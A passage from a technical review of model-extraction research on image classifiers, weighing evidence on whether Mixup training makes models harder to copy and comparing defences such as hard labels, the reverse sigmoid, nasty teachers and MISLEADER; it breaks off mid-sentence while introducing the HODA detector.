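The first measure was 3.73 for the plain teacher and 5.32 for the Mixup teacher, as their account predicts. But it was also 5.19 for the teacher trained with cropping and flipping, whose AlexNet student did better than the plain teacher's. A second measure, of how tightly each class clusters in the teacher's internal features, has the same problem. It was 0.739 for the plain teacher, 0.793 for the Mixup teacher and 0.886 for the cropping-and-flipping teacher. Of the three, the teacher with the tightest clusters had the best AlexNet student.

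They also compared the teachers' probabilities with the labels groups of people gave the same pictures. If Mixup had destroyed information about which classes resemble each other, the Mixup teacher should have been further from the human labels than the plain teacher. It was slightly closer, with an average divergence of 0.641 against 0.656. This result doesn't support the explanation, but it doesn't rule it out, because the divergence depends on a model's general confidence as well as on which classes it treats as similar.

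### Answers that are already soft

Choi, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Mixup in Knowledge Distillation*, trained teachers and students with and without Mixup, in all four combinations. They used CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 student, and teachers from the small ResNet-20 to the much deeper ResNet-110. Under the same settings, a Mixup-trained teacher always produced a less accurate student than an ordinary teacher, even when the Mixup-trained teacher was itself more accurate.

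With a ResNet-110 teacher, the student reached 74.98% accuracy when neither network used Mixup and 73.92% when both did. With a ResNet-20 teacher, the figures were 71.78% and 70.60%. These drops of just over a point are much smaller than AlexNet's, and they combine Mixup's effect on the teacher with its effect on the student. Replacing the large teacher with the small one lowered the student's accuracy by about three times as much.

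To look for a cause, Choi and colleagues plotted the networks' features for five similar classes (baby, boy, girl, man and woman) and five unrelated ones, including apples and rockets. Mixup scattered the images of the similar classes, which made those classes overlap more, but kept the unrelated classes apart. Students of Mixup-trained teachers showed the same scattering. The researchers confirmed the scattering with the V-score, a measure of how well groups in the features match the true classes. The score fell on both training and test images.

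This is almost the opposite of Das and colleagues' explanation that Mixup packs each class too tightly. Both observations could be correct, because Das and colleagues averaged over ten fairly distinct classes, while the scattering appeared among classes that are hard to tell apart. Neither study shows that the change in the features weakens the students.

The better-supported part of the 2022 study concerns temperature. Distillation usually flattens the teacher's probabilities so that the small ones have more influence on the student. It uses MixMatch's sharpening formula, but with a temperature above 1 instead of below 1. For example, teacher probabilities of (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) become (0.53, 0.30, 0.17) at a temperature of 4 and (0.37, 0.33, 0.30) at 20.

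A Mixup-trained network already gives less confident answers, so flattening them further with a high temperature can leave little difference between the classes. The results above are for a temperature of 4. Choi and colleagues got better students from Mixup-trained teachers when they lowered it to 1, and they conclude that a lower temperature can recover the lost accuracy. Das and colleagues used a temperature of 20, which may be one reason their AlexNet student lost so much accuracy.

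To fix this, Choi and colleagues drop the fixed temperature and divide each set of raw scores by its own standard deviation, which puts confident and unconfident networks on a similar scale. They also blend only part of each batch when training the student. With one pair of networks, the student then reached 75.38% accuracy without blending, 76.06% with a tenth of the batch blended and 75.69% with all of it blended. With another pair, accuracy rose with more blending, from 75.06% to 77.92%.

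All the teachers in these tests of the remedy were trained without Mixup, because the researchers saw no benefit in a Mixup-trained teacher. The results therefore show that the remedy can improve a student, but not that it repairs the damage from a Mixup-trained teacher.

### Teachers of equal accuracy

Mixup changes both a teacher's accuracy and the character of its answers, and a more accurate teacher usually produces a better student. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Equally Critical*, separated these effects by matching teachers for accuracy. They trained ResNet-18 teachers with different augmentations and saved each one when it first came within one percentage point of a set accuracy. Students of the same design then learned from the teachers' probabilities at a temperature of 2, with the true labels used only for their final layers.

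The next table compares students of Mixup-trained teachers with students of equally accurate teachers trained without augmentation. Changes in student accuracy are in percentage points. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Teacher accuracies | Cases where Mixup helped | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% to 80% | 2 of 8 | +0.05 | −1.80 to +4.50 |
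| CIFAR-100 | 2% to 50% | 1 of 6 | −0.42 | −1.28 to +0.98 |
| TinyImageNet | 2% to 40% | 0 of 5 | −1.25 | −2.01 to −0.34 |

Most of these teachers were far from fully trained, and no provider would sell access to a classifier that is right 10% of the time. The most accurate teacher on each dataset is the closest to a real service. Training these teachers with Mixup lowered the student's accuracy by 1.65, 1.28 and 2.01 points on the three datasets.

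Those losses are consistent but not much larger than the error in matching teachers by accuracy. Two teachers counted as 80% accurate could differ by up to two points, and the students followed their teachers' accuracy closely. Yang and colleagues also describe their results inconsistently. In one caption, they describe Mixup as increasingly helpful on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as teachers improve, but their figures show it doing harm at the highest accuracies. They also report that Mixup improved the students in a longer CIFAR-10 test with 70% accurate teachers. The evidence supports only their own conclusion that Mixup in the teacher doesn't consistently help.

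Random cropping made a much larger difference than Mixup. When the CIFAR-10 teachers were 70% accurate, students reached 75.37% accuracy if the teacher had trained on randomly cropped pictures, 67.59% if it had trained without augmentation, and 65.79% if it had trained with Mixup. The students' pictures were also randomly cropped, and a teacher trained on such pictures probably labels them better. If that explains the difference, a provider that trains on blends might give more useful answers to a user who sends blends, as in Active Mixup.

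### Are overfitted classifiers harder to copy?

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) conjecture in *SoK* that when a defence against one attack changes a model's exposure to another, overfitting and memorisation are often the reason. *ML-DOCTOR* provides the main evidence that this applies to extraction. Liu and colleagues trained five architectures on each of four image datasets: Fashion-MNIST, two sets of faces (CelebA and UTKFace), and STL10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. They then copied all 20 classifiers, using soft labels and surrogates of the same architecture.

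They defined the overfitting level as accuracy on the training images minus accuracy on test images, and found that fidelity was lower where this gap was larger. But all 20 classifiers scored 100% on their training images, so

$$\text{overfitting level} = 1 - \text{test accuracy}.$$

This comparison doesn't separate overfitting from low accuracy, so it can't show that memorisation makes a classifier harder to copy. The result matches the pattern in *Attackers Can Do Better*, where more accurate classifiers were often easier to copy faithfully.

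The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of overfitting from the effects of dataset size and difficulty. A ResNet-18 trained on Fashion-MNIST was 90.9% accurate, and its copy reached 92.7% fidelity. For STL10, both figures were 52.4%. Liu and colleagues divided each dataset into four equal parts and gave the user one of them, which would be 17,500 images for Fashion-MNIST but only 3,250 for STL10. The user therefore had far fewer queries for the STL10 classifier, which was harder to copy.

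A better test kept the dataset and architecture fixed and varied how long the provider trained. On UTKFace and CelebA, fidelity fell as training went from 10 passes through the data to 100, then levelled off. Over the same period, membership inference (working out whether a given picture was in the training data) became easier, which is a sign of memorisation. This suggests that a model that has memorised more is harder to copy.

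In another experiment, they reduced memorisation directly, with mixed results. They trained a small network using DP-SGD, a privacy method that limits each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise. Membership inference then did little better than guessing. The table gives results in per cent for one of two privacy settings, with a user who had new images from the same collection.

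| Dataset | Provider's accuracy: ordinary | Provider's accuracy: DP-SGD | Fidelity: ordinary | Fidelity: DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 70.6 | 65.4 | 80.3 | 90.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.3 | 83.0 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| STL10 | 51.6 | 34.7 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| UTKFace | 81.8 | 69.8 | 90.7 | 84.5 |

On CelebA, the provider's model became less accurate and much easier to copy, which fits the overfitting explanation. Fidelity was also far above the provider's accuracy. Fidelity fell on the other three datasets, by 16 points on STL10. The added noise may have damaged those classifiers in ways that Mixup wouldn't, so we can't predict from this result what Mixup would do, but it does show that less memorisation doesn't always make copying easier.

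### From distillation to extraction

A distillation student usually learns from the teacher's own training images, and Das and colleagues name this as a key gap in their study. An ordinary classifier is nearly certain about pictures it has trained on, so it answers differently on new ones. In the *ML-DOCTOR* tests, users with some of the provider's training images made worse copies than users with new images. For the same small network on CelebA, fidelity was 75.4% with training images and 80.3% with new ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that overconfident answers contain less information, but the users with training images also had 30% fewer images.

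Mixup makes a network less certain about its training images, so it could affect a student most when those same images are used as queries. A customer who sends other images might see a smaller or different effect.

Customers can also choose how to use the answers. If a service returns all the probabilities, a user can apply any temperature to them, including 1. They can even apply the rescaling that Choi and colleagues propose, which seems to require the raw scores $z_k$. Since

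$$\log p_k = z_k - \log\sum_j e^{z_j},$$

the logarithms of the probabilities differ from the raw scores only by an amount that is the same for every class. Their standard deviation is therefore identical. A user who tests several temperatures on held-back answers could avoid much of the harm that distillation studies found at high ones, at no extra cost in training queries. Severe rounding, or a service that returns only the top score, would make this harder.

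Temperature has no effect on hard labels, because flattening the probabilities doesn't change which one is highest. A provider that returns only hard labels already withholds most of the information that Mixup is supposed to remove.

Another limitation of the distillation studies is that they report the student's accuracy and not its fidelity, which is the measure this question needs. Using the limits from the Active Mixup discussion, the AlexNet student's fidelity could be anywhere from 62.1% to 91.7% with the plain teacher, and from 58.2% to 84.6% with the Mixup teacher. Fidelity probably fell with the Mixup teacher, because such a large loss of accuracy usually brings disagreement with it. Accuracy and fidelity dropped together in *ADS-C* (2026), which tested a defence that alters the provider's answers. But a loss of one or two points in accuracy, as in the other two studies, is weak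 evidence about fidelity.

Mixup therefore looks like poor protection against copying. At worst, it lowered a student's accuracy by 5.5 points, at a temperature that few users would need to choose. A copier could easily make up the smaller drops in other cases by sending more queries or starting from a better pretrained network.

### A comparison case: adversarially trained classifiers

In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) ran the right kind of experiment for a different training method, adversarial training. This method adds deliberately altered images, with their correct labels, to the training set so that the model learns to resist such alterations. They trained classifiers with and without it, then extracted both kinds.

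The provider's model for SVHN house numbers was a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers adversarially trained eight versions of it, using images altered by two methods at four strengths each. The user followed the *Knockoff Nets* method, sending shrunken ImageNet photographs to the model and training a VGG-16 surrogate on the soft labels it returned. The table gives fidelity in per cent.

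| Provider's training | Provider's accuracy | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1 | 57.5 | 72.0 | 84.8 |
| Adversarial, average of eight | 96.4 | 62.3 | 75.6 | 86.1 |
| Adversarial, lowest and highest | 96.3 to 96.5 | 59.7 to 65.8 | 72.6 to 78.7 | 84.6 to 87.4 |

At 15,000 and 25,000 queries, every adversarially trained classifier was easier to copy than the ordinary one. At 50,000, seven of the eight still were, but the average advantage had shrunk from 4.8 points to 1.3. The provider's accuracy hardly changed, so it can't explain the difference. A study that tested only 50,000 queries might have missed the effect.

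The results have some weaknesses. Two of the eight classifiers have identical accuracy and fidelity figures at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries, which is probably a copying error in the table. Adversarial training enlarged the provider's training set, so some of the advantage could come from the extra examples. The study has no control with the same number of ordinary augmented images.

Surrogates of the adversarially trained classifiers also resisted altered images better than surrogates of the ordinary ones, even though the user had sent only unaltered photographs. They had acquired this resistance from the classifiers' answers alone, and surrogates might acquire traits that come from Mixup in the same way. For instance, a surrogate could learn to change its answers more gradually between two photographs even if its user never blended any.

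However, adversarial training isn't a good guide to whether Mixup makes a classifier easier or harder to copy, because it keeps each picture's original label, while Mixup changes the labels too. In the tests by Das and colleagues, the methods that helped AlexNet also differed from those that hurt it in whether they changed the labels.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The same design would work for Mixup with a few additions. A researcher would train five classifiers with ordinary cropping and flipping, and five more with Mixup added, changing only the random seed within each group. All ten should train to completion, as a provider's model would.

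The user would send the provider's model 1,000, 5,000, 15,000 or 50,000 images from outside its training set, either of the same kind as the training images or unrelated to them. The model would return either hard or soft labels. That makes 16 settings for each of the ten classifiers, or 160 surrogates. Training each surrogate once with Mixup and once without would separate the effect of the provider's Mixup from the effect of the user's. This would double the total to 320 surrogates, still fewer than the 540 in *Attackers Can Do Better*. A smaller extra test could use blended images as queries to check whether a model trained on blends gives more useful answers to them.

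Differences in the provider's accuracy would still be a problem. Stopping the better classifier early to match their accuracy would make it unlike a finished product. A simpler solution would be to report fidelity separately on the test images that both kinds of classifier get right and on those that both get wrong. If Mixup raised fidelity only by turning some of the provider's mistakes into correct answers, the difference in fidelity would disappear within these groups.

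The researcher should also measure how often two of the provider's classifiers, trained from different seeds, agree. Mixup might make all networks trained on a task more alike, including those not trained on the provider's answers. In that case, a rise in fidelity would be weak evidence about how much the answers help someone copy the classifier.

For soft labels, the researcher should try a fixed temperature of 4 as well as a temperature tuned separately for each classifier, counting any queries used for tuning. The possible explanations predict different results for Mixup's effect on fidelity:

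| Explanation | Soft labels, temperature 4 | Soft labels, tuned temperature | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup removes information about resemblance | Lower | Lower | Little change |
| Mixup only makes the answers too soft | Lower | Little change | Little change |
| Mixup reduces overfitting | Higher | Higher | Higher |

The differences may be small. On 10,000 test images, a fidelity of 90% has a standard error of 0.3 points from the choice of images, and randomness in training can add more. A one-point difference between two single surrogates would therefore be weak evidence, so the design needs five classifiers of each kind.

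## Defences that change the provider's answers or model

Providers can also make copying harder deliberately, rather than relying on Mixup to do so. Any such defence faces the same difficulty, because the correct answers that honest customers need are also what a surrogate learns from. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Isolation and Induction*, accept that copying is generally inevitable if a user can send enough inputs that are close enough to the provider's own data.

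Many customers need only the top class, so the provider can distort the other probabilities. The provider can also give poor answers to inputs unlike the ones the service was built for, because customers rarely send them. *ADS-C* suggests comparing the accuracy a defence takes from the provider's model with the accuracy it takes from the surrogate. If the two losses are equal, the defence is no better than offering a worse model.

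### Returning only the top class

The simplest defence is to return hard labels. This doesn't reduce accuracy, but honest users lose the confidence scores, so a clinic, for example, could no longer use them to send uncertain scans to a doctor.

Guo and colleagues measured how much this hinders a copier who sends 50,000 images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Provider's model | Surrogate trained on probabilities | Surrogate trained on hard labels |
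|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.46 | 99.39 | 98.84 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.89 | 71.58 | 57.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.71 | 79.55 | 69.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.63 | 50.89 | 27.44 |

The user's images were a poor match for some tasks. They were handwritten characters for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 photographs for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Users with better images have done far better with hard labels, as the CIFAR-10 copies in *Attackers Can Do Better* showed.

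Returning only hard labels forces the user to send more queries. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 78% fidelity using 4,800 queries with probabilities, and needed 19,200 with only hard labels. At the $1 to $10 per thousand queries they cite, the extra 14,400 would cost between $14 and $144. Rounding the probabilities, as some live services do, withholds less information than returning only hard labels.

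A provider could go further and return a wrong class at random. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested this on classifiers of linked items, changing 10% of the answers, and found copying still hard to prevent. Honest users would also get many more wrong answers, since at that rate a service that was 95% accurate would drop to about 86%.

### Misleading probabilities with the right top class

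Lee and colleagues wanted to keep returning probabilities but make them bad training material. Their method, the reverse sigmoid, lowers high probabilities and raises low ones. With $p_k$ for the model's probability for class $k$, the service returns

$$\hat p_k = c\left[p_k-\beta\left(\frac{p_k^{\gamma}}{p_k^{\gamma}+(1-p_k)^{\gamma}}-\frac12\right)\right],$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the change, $\gamma$ sets its shape, and $c$ makes the results add up to 1.

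Suppose the model assigns a picture probabilities of 0.80 for cat, 0.19 for fox and 0.01 for truck. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the terms in square brackets are 0.633, 0.364 and 0.419. Dividing by their sum, 1.416, gives 0.45 for cat, 0.26 for fox and 0.30 for truck. An honest user still gets the right answer, cat, but a surrogate trained on these probabilities learns to rank truck above fox for this picture.

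The next table shows the effect on a surrogate with 19,200 queries, in per cent.

| Task | Provider's accuracy: before / after | Surrogate's fidelity: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 / 99 | 93 / 68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87 / 87 | 95 / 70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 / 73 | 82 / 40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43 / 43 | 48 / 2 |
| STL-10 | 51 / 51 | 62 / 37 |
| IMDB film reviews | 81 / 81 | 84 / 60 |

The formula can change the top class when the model is unsure, which explains the small loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. It distorts the confidence scores more. On MNIST, each class's probability changed by 0.17 on average. If the model was nearly certain of a digit, a change of that size across ten classes means its reported confidence fell from about 100% to about 15%.

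Lee and colleagues also reported the strongest counter-result. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate that used only the top class reached 78% fidelity, close to the 82% without any defence. They point out that attackers can do this against any defence that preserves the top class. They tried and failed to undo the distortion, but *ADS-C* reports that later attacks can learn to reverse fixed distortions of this kind.

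The defence in *ADS-C* therefore computes a different distortion for each input. The provider trains a small stand-in for the copier's network and estimates, for each class $k$, how much the stand-in would suffer from believing in that class a little more. Call this estimate $\Delta_k$. The service then returns

$$\hat p_k \propto p_k\,e^{\lambda\Delta_k},$$

which moves probability towards the most harmful classes. An earlier version, designed for language models, used the same $\lambda$ for every input. On CIFAR-100, at one setting, it cost the student 5.9 points of accuracy and the provider's own model 12.2, far worse than break-even. Some inputs had a close runner-up, so a small push changed the answer, while others had such a large lead that the same push did almost nothing.

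*ADS-C* limits the push separately for each input. If $t$ is the top class, it stays on top as long as

$$\lambda \le \min_{k:\,\Delta_k>\Delta_t}\ \frac{\log p_t-\log p_k}{\Delta_k-\Delta_t}.$$

The provider's accuracy then does not change, while the student loses 29.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.4 on CIFAR-100 and 13.3 on TinyImageNet. The paper describes this as no loss to users, but that is true only of the top class, because the method can raise a second class's score almost to that of the first.

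A copier who uses only hard labels does as well as without the defence. In two tests, this copier beat one who used the distorted probabilities, by 17.1 points and 29.7 points. The paper acknowledges this limit and claims only to remove the advantage of using probabilities. A provider whose customers don't need the probabilities could get the same protection by not returning them.

### The nasty teacher

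A provider can also build the distortion into the model. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, call the result a nasty teacher. They first train an ordinary network $a$, then train a second network $f$ of the same design to classify correctly while giving probabilities as different as possible from those of $a$. With $f^{\tau}$ and $a^{\tau}$ for the two networks' probabilities at temperature $\tau$, the objective is

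$$\min_f\ \sum_i \Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)-\omega\tau^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f^{\tau}(x_i)\,\|\,a^{\tau}(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term keeps the model accurate, and the second rewards misleading probabilities. The weight $\omega$ is small, between 0.004 and 0.01, so training prioritises accuracy. The trained model tends to give high scores to several classes at once, such as "bird" and "dog" for a picture of a bird.

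In tests, the provider's model lost between 0.02 and 2.60 percentage points of accuracy. Its confidence scores also became less reliable. A later study measured an expected calibration error of 16.47% for a nasty ResNet-50, compared with 9.42% for an ordinary one. This error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

The effect on students ranged from mild to severe. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 student's accuracy fell from 95.39% to 93.41%. On CIFAR-100, a small MobileNetV2's accuracy fell from 73.11% to 3.45%, a far larger drop than ordinary Mixup training caused.

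Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) later got around this protection in *Distilling the Undistillable*. Their students, trained from the same kind of teacher, recovered most or all of the lost accuracy. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of students of a ResNet-18 teacher, and the last column shows the better result from their two methods.

| Task and student | No teacher | Ordinary teacher | Nasty teacher | Nasty teacher, after the counter-attack |
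|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 89.58 | 89.30 | 31.73 | 90.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ShuffleNetV2 | 91.03 | 91.17 | 79.73 | 91.93 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 68.90 | 72.75 | 3.15 | 71.06 |
| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNetV2 | 71.43 | 74.43 | 63.67 | 75.23 |
| TinyImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 55.69 | 61.00 | 0.85 | 61.01 |
| TinyImageNet, ShuffleNetV2 | 60.30 | 63.45 | 23.78 | 62.09 |

Most of these students also learned from the true labels, which a copier usually lacks. But Jandial and colleagues repeated part of the test without true labels, and a ShuffleNetV2 student on CIFAR-100 still improved from 64.41% to 74.17%.

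They then proposed a stronger nasty teacher. On CIFAR-10 it lowered a ShuffleNetV2 student's accuracy to 73.23%, from 79.73% with the original version, but the provider's own accuracy fell from 95.09% to 92.99%. They compared the two versions using only ordinary distillation, so the comparison doesn't show how well the stronger one resists their own counter-attack.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes Beowulf, a defence that adds dummy classes during training to move the boundaries between the real classes.

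### Isolation and Induction: bad answers to unusual images

A defence that keeps the right top class for every input can't stop a copier who uses hard labels. Some defences therefore return wrong classes for inputs that don't resemble the provider's data. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes one called adaptive misinformation, which first checks whether each query looks unusual. Guo and colleagues instead trained the model to give these wrong answers without a separate check.

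During training, the provider keeps a stand-in surrogate $g$ beside its own model $f$. The total loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{correct}} + \gamma_1 L_{\text{isolation}} + \gamma_2 L_{\text{induction}}.$$

$L_{\text{correct}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on the provider's data. $L_{\text{isolation}}$ compares the direction $g$'s weights would move when learning the true labels with the direction they would move when learning $f$'s answers. It is lowest when the two directions are opposite, so that learning from $f$ makes the surrogate worse. $L_{\text{induction}}$ uses images from a different task and trains $f$ to give answers close to what $g$ already predicts, so that $g$ learns little from them.

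The defence lowered accuracy for honest users by 0.06 to 1.13 points. The next table gives the surrogate's accuracy in per cent, with the same 50,000 queries as in the hard-label comparison.

| Task | Probabilities: undefended / defended | Hard labels: undefended / defended |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.39 / 89.02 | 98.84 / 95.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 71.58 / 20.12 | 57.95 / 10.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.55 / 69.54 | 69.60 / 60.33 |
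| CIFAR-100 | 50.89 / 9.71 | 27.44 / 22.01 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the hard-label surrogate did little better than guessing. The defence was much weaker on CIFAR-100, where the hard-label surrogate, which ignores the probabilities, did more than twice as well as one trained on them. Guo and colleagues report this weakness and found that adding a second defence lowered the hard-label surrogate's score to about 13%.

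The defence also depends on the copier having unsuitable images. When the copier started from 150 of the provider's own training images and made altered versions of them, the defence barely changed the Fashion-MNIST surrogate trained on probabilities (71.09% undefended, 70.81% defended). This is the main counter-result, and it follows from the design because the model has to classify such images correctly for honest customers.

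The defended model answers as fast as an ordinary one, while the three other defences in the comparison took about 2 to 25 times as long.

### MISLEADER: training against an imagined copier

In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object that copiers often do have suitable images. In their setting, the provider therefore can't rely on copiers' queries looking suspicious and has to treat every customer alike. It replaces its original model $f$ with a defended model $d$, which customers query instead.

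The problem has two levels because the surrogate depends on the answers $d$ gives. Let $P$ be the provider's data, $Q$ the copier's queries, and $U$ the agreement between two models on a scale from 0 to 1. The provider wants to solve

$$\max_d\ \big[U(f,d;P)-\lambda\,U(g,f;Q)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad g=\arg\min_{g'}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,\mathcal L\big(g'(x),d(x)\big).$$

At the lower level, the copier trains the best surrogate $g$ it can from $d$'s answers. At the upper level, the provider chooses $d$ to agree with $f$ on ordinary inputs while making that surrogate differ from $f$ as much as possible. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the provider is willing to give up for protection.

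The provider knows neither $Q$ nor $g$, so it has to imitate both. The imitation queries are altered copies of its own training images, which it crops, flips, distorts, recolours or turns grey. Calling this altered data $\tilde P$, the provider solves

$$\min_d\ \max_g\ \Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\mathcal L\big(f(x),d(x)\big)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tilde P}\,\mathcal L\big(g(x),d(x)\big)\Big].$$

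Training alternates between the two sides:

1. Train a stand-in surrogate for a few steps to match $d$ on the altered images.
2. Adjust $d$ to match $f$ and the true labels on the ordinary images, and to differ from the stand-in on the altered ones.
3. Repeat with the next batch.

The provider does this separately for three architectures, ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121, and returns the average of their probabilities. Cheng and colleagues found that a surrogate copies a single defended network best when it has the same architecture, and no single surrogate has the same architecture as a mixture of three. Each customer query must pass through all three networks.

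The first formula pushes the surrogate away from the original model's answers. The second only pushes it away from the defended model's probabilities, and a surrogate can get many probabilities wrong and still choose the right class.

Cheng and colleagues tested the defence mainly against attacks that generate their own images. When the service returned probabilities, these attacks used 20 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 200 million on CIFAR-100. When it returned hard labels, they used 8 million and 10 million respectively. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy in per cent. The attack in the last row uses the *Knockoff Nets* method, with real images.

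| Attack and surrogate | CIFAR-10: undefended / defended | CIFAR-100: undefended / defended |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, ResNet-18 | 87.36 / 40.70 | 58.72 / 15.28 |
| Probabilities, MobileNetV2 | 75.23 / 39.82 | 28.36 / 7.71 |
| Probabilities, DenseNet-121 | 73.89 / 31.73 | 27.28 / 4.87 |
| Hard labels, ResNet-18 | 84.67 / 71.04 | 72.57 / 55.82 |
| Hard labels, MobileNetV2 | 79.28 / 67.46 | 62.71 / 46.03 |
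| Hard labels, DenseNet-121 | 68.87 / 60.43 | 63.58 / 45.82 |
| *Knockoff Nets* | 85.39 / 54.85 | 53.04 / 28.76 |

With MISLEADER, accuracy for honest users rose from 94.91% to 95.46% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.71% to 78.15% on CIFAR-100, probably because averaging several networks usually improves accuracy. *Let Them Steal* (2026) lists MISLEADER among defences that trade accuracy for security, but the reported accuracies don't show such a trade. Cheng and colleagues don't report how the defence affects the reliability of the confidence scores.

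MISLEADER is much less effective against surrogates trained on hard labels. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 surrogate by 47 points when the surrogate was trained on probabilities, but by only 14 when it was trained on hard labels. The best rival defence lowered the hard-label surrogate's accuracy to 73.93%, less than three points above the result for MISLEADER. On CIFAR-100, another rival did slightly better than MISLEADER against the same type of surrogate. No one seems to have published an attack aimed at MISLEADER, so these hard-label results are the strongest evidence against it so far.

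It is also unclear how much the two-level training contributes, because the paper doesn't report a control with the same three networks but without the term for the stand-in surrogate.

Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for the defence. If the copier's generated images follow a distribution $P_g$, they prove that the surrogate's average loss on real images and on generated ones can differ by at most

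$$2\rho L\,W_1(P,P_g),$$

where $W_1$ measures the distance between the two kinds of image, and $\rho$ and $L$ limit how fast the loss and the models can change. They suggest that the defence widens this distance and so makes copying harder. But the result is only an upper limit. A larger distance allows a worse copy without forcing one.

### "Undistillable" models

In *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025) call a model undistillable if no student that learns from its probabilities becomes more accurate than the same student network trained alone with label smoothing. Label smoothing uses the true labels but moves a little probability to the other classes, so the label for a cat image might be 0.9 "cat" with the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over the other classes.

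Their method removes the differences between the model's answers to images of the same class. If one cat gets a little "dog" and another a little "fox", a student learns something about each cat. If every cat gets the same answer, the student learns only that they are cats. With $q_x$ for the model's answer to image $x$, and $\bar q_y$ for its average answer to images of class $y$, the conditional mutual information is

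$$I = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_x\,\|\,\bar q_y\big)\Big].$$

For two cats with answers (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), the average answer is (0.8, 0.2) and $I$ is about 0.032. If both answers were (0.8, 0.2), $I$ would be 0.

A student can make small differences larger by changing the temperature. The provider therefore trains against the worst case. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,q_x)\big]+\lambda\max_{\alpha} I_{\alpha},$$

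where $I_\alpha$ is the same quantity at temperature $1/\alpha$, and each class can have its own $\alpha$.

Ye and colleagues trained students with seven distillation methods, including some designed to defeat defences. The table gives the best student's result for each defended model, in per cent.

| Task, provider's model and student | Student alone | Reverse sigmoid | Nasty teacher | New method |
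|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 and ShuffleNetV2 | 72.65 | 73.55 | 72.83 | 72.53 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 | 78.76 | 78.88 | 79.26 | 78.64 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 and ResNet-18 | 63.56 | 64.32 | 64.67 | 63.28 |

The new method was the only one of eight whose students never beat the network trained alone. It also slightly raised the provider's accuracy, for example from 73.31% to 73.69% for a ResNet-34 on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the calibration error rose much less than with the nasty teacher, from 9.42% to 11.24%.

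"Undistillable" is still a misleading name for the result. The best distilled students fell short of the yardstick by less than 0.3 points in every test, so they were still good classifiers. Ye and colleagues also tried 13 strengths of label smoothing and chose one whose student beat all the distilled ones, so the yardstick depends partly on the conclusion it is meant to test.

The yardstick also requires true labels, as did the standard distillation students. The results support the sceptical argument that someone who already has labelled data gains little from the provider. They are weaker evidence about a copier without labels. Among the seven methods, *Knockoff Nets* comes closest to that case, and its surrogates of the new CIFAR-100 models reached between 60.58% and 66.89%. For the VGG-16 model with a VGG-11 surrogate, its copy was the best from any of the eight defences.

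### Hard labels and Mixup

The reverse sigmoid, *ADS-C*, Isolation and Induction, and MISLEADER were all tested against surrogates trained on hard labels. The first two barely affect such a surrogate, by design. The other two lowered its accuracy, but usually by much less than they did when the surrogate was trained on probabilities. The main tests of the nasty teacher and the "undistillable" models used surrogates trained on probabilities. Both defences keep the provider's model accurate on ordinary images, so its hard labels should remain useful to someone training a surrogate.

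No one seems to have tested any of these defences against a surrogate trained with Mixup. The surrogates in the 2018 study trained on shifted and flipped images, and the copier that MISLEADER assumes uses altered images but not blended ones.

A defence that never changes the top class would not have affected the MixMatch surrogates of Dziedzic and colleagues. They learned from hard labels, so they would have received the same labels and reached the same fidelity. The effect of Isolation and Induction or MISLEADER is harder to predict, because both can change the top class on unusual images. The MixMatch users had images from the provider's own collections, which both defences answer accurately, so the protection would probably be small. The defences might work better against a user who sends blended images, as in Active Mixup, because an image that is half horse and half ship may be unusual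 enough to get a wrong answer.

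## Defences that detect copying, raise its cost or prove it afterwards

A provider that doesn't want to alter its answers can watch for users who seem to be building a copy, make their queries more expensive, or try to prove afterwards that a rival's model is a copy. Most detectors assume that a copier has no images like the provider's own and so sends unusual ones.

### HODA: how hard the queries are

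Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, measure how difficult each query is for the provider's model. The provider saves 11 snapshots of the model during training and runs each query through all of them. An easy image gets its final label early and keeps it, while a hard one changes label until late in training. With $c_h(x)$ for the class that snapshot $h$ gives to image $x$, the hardness is

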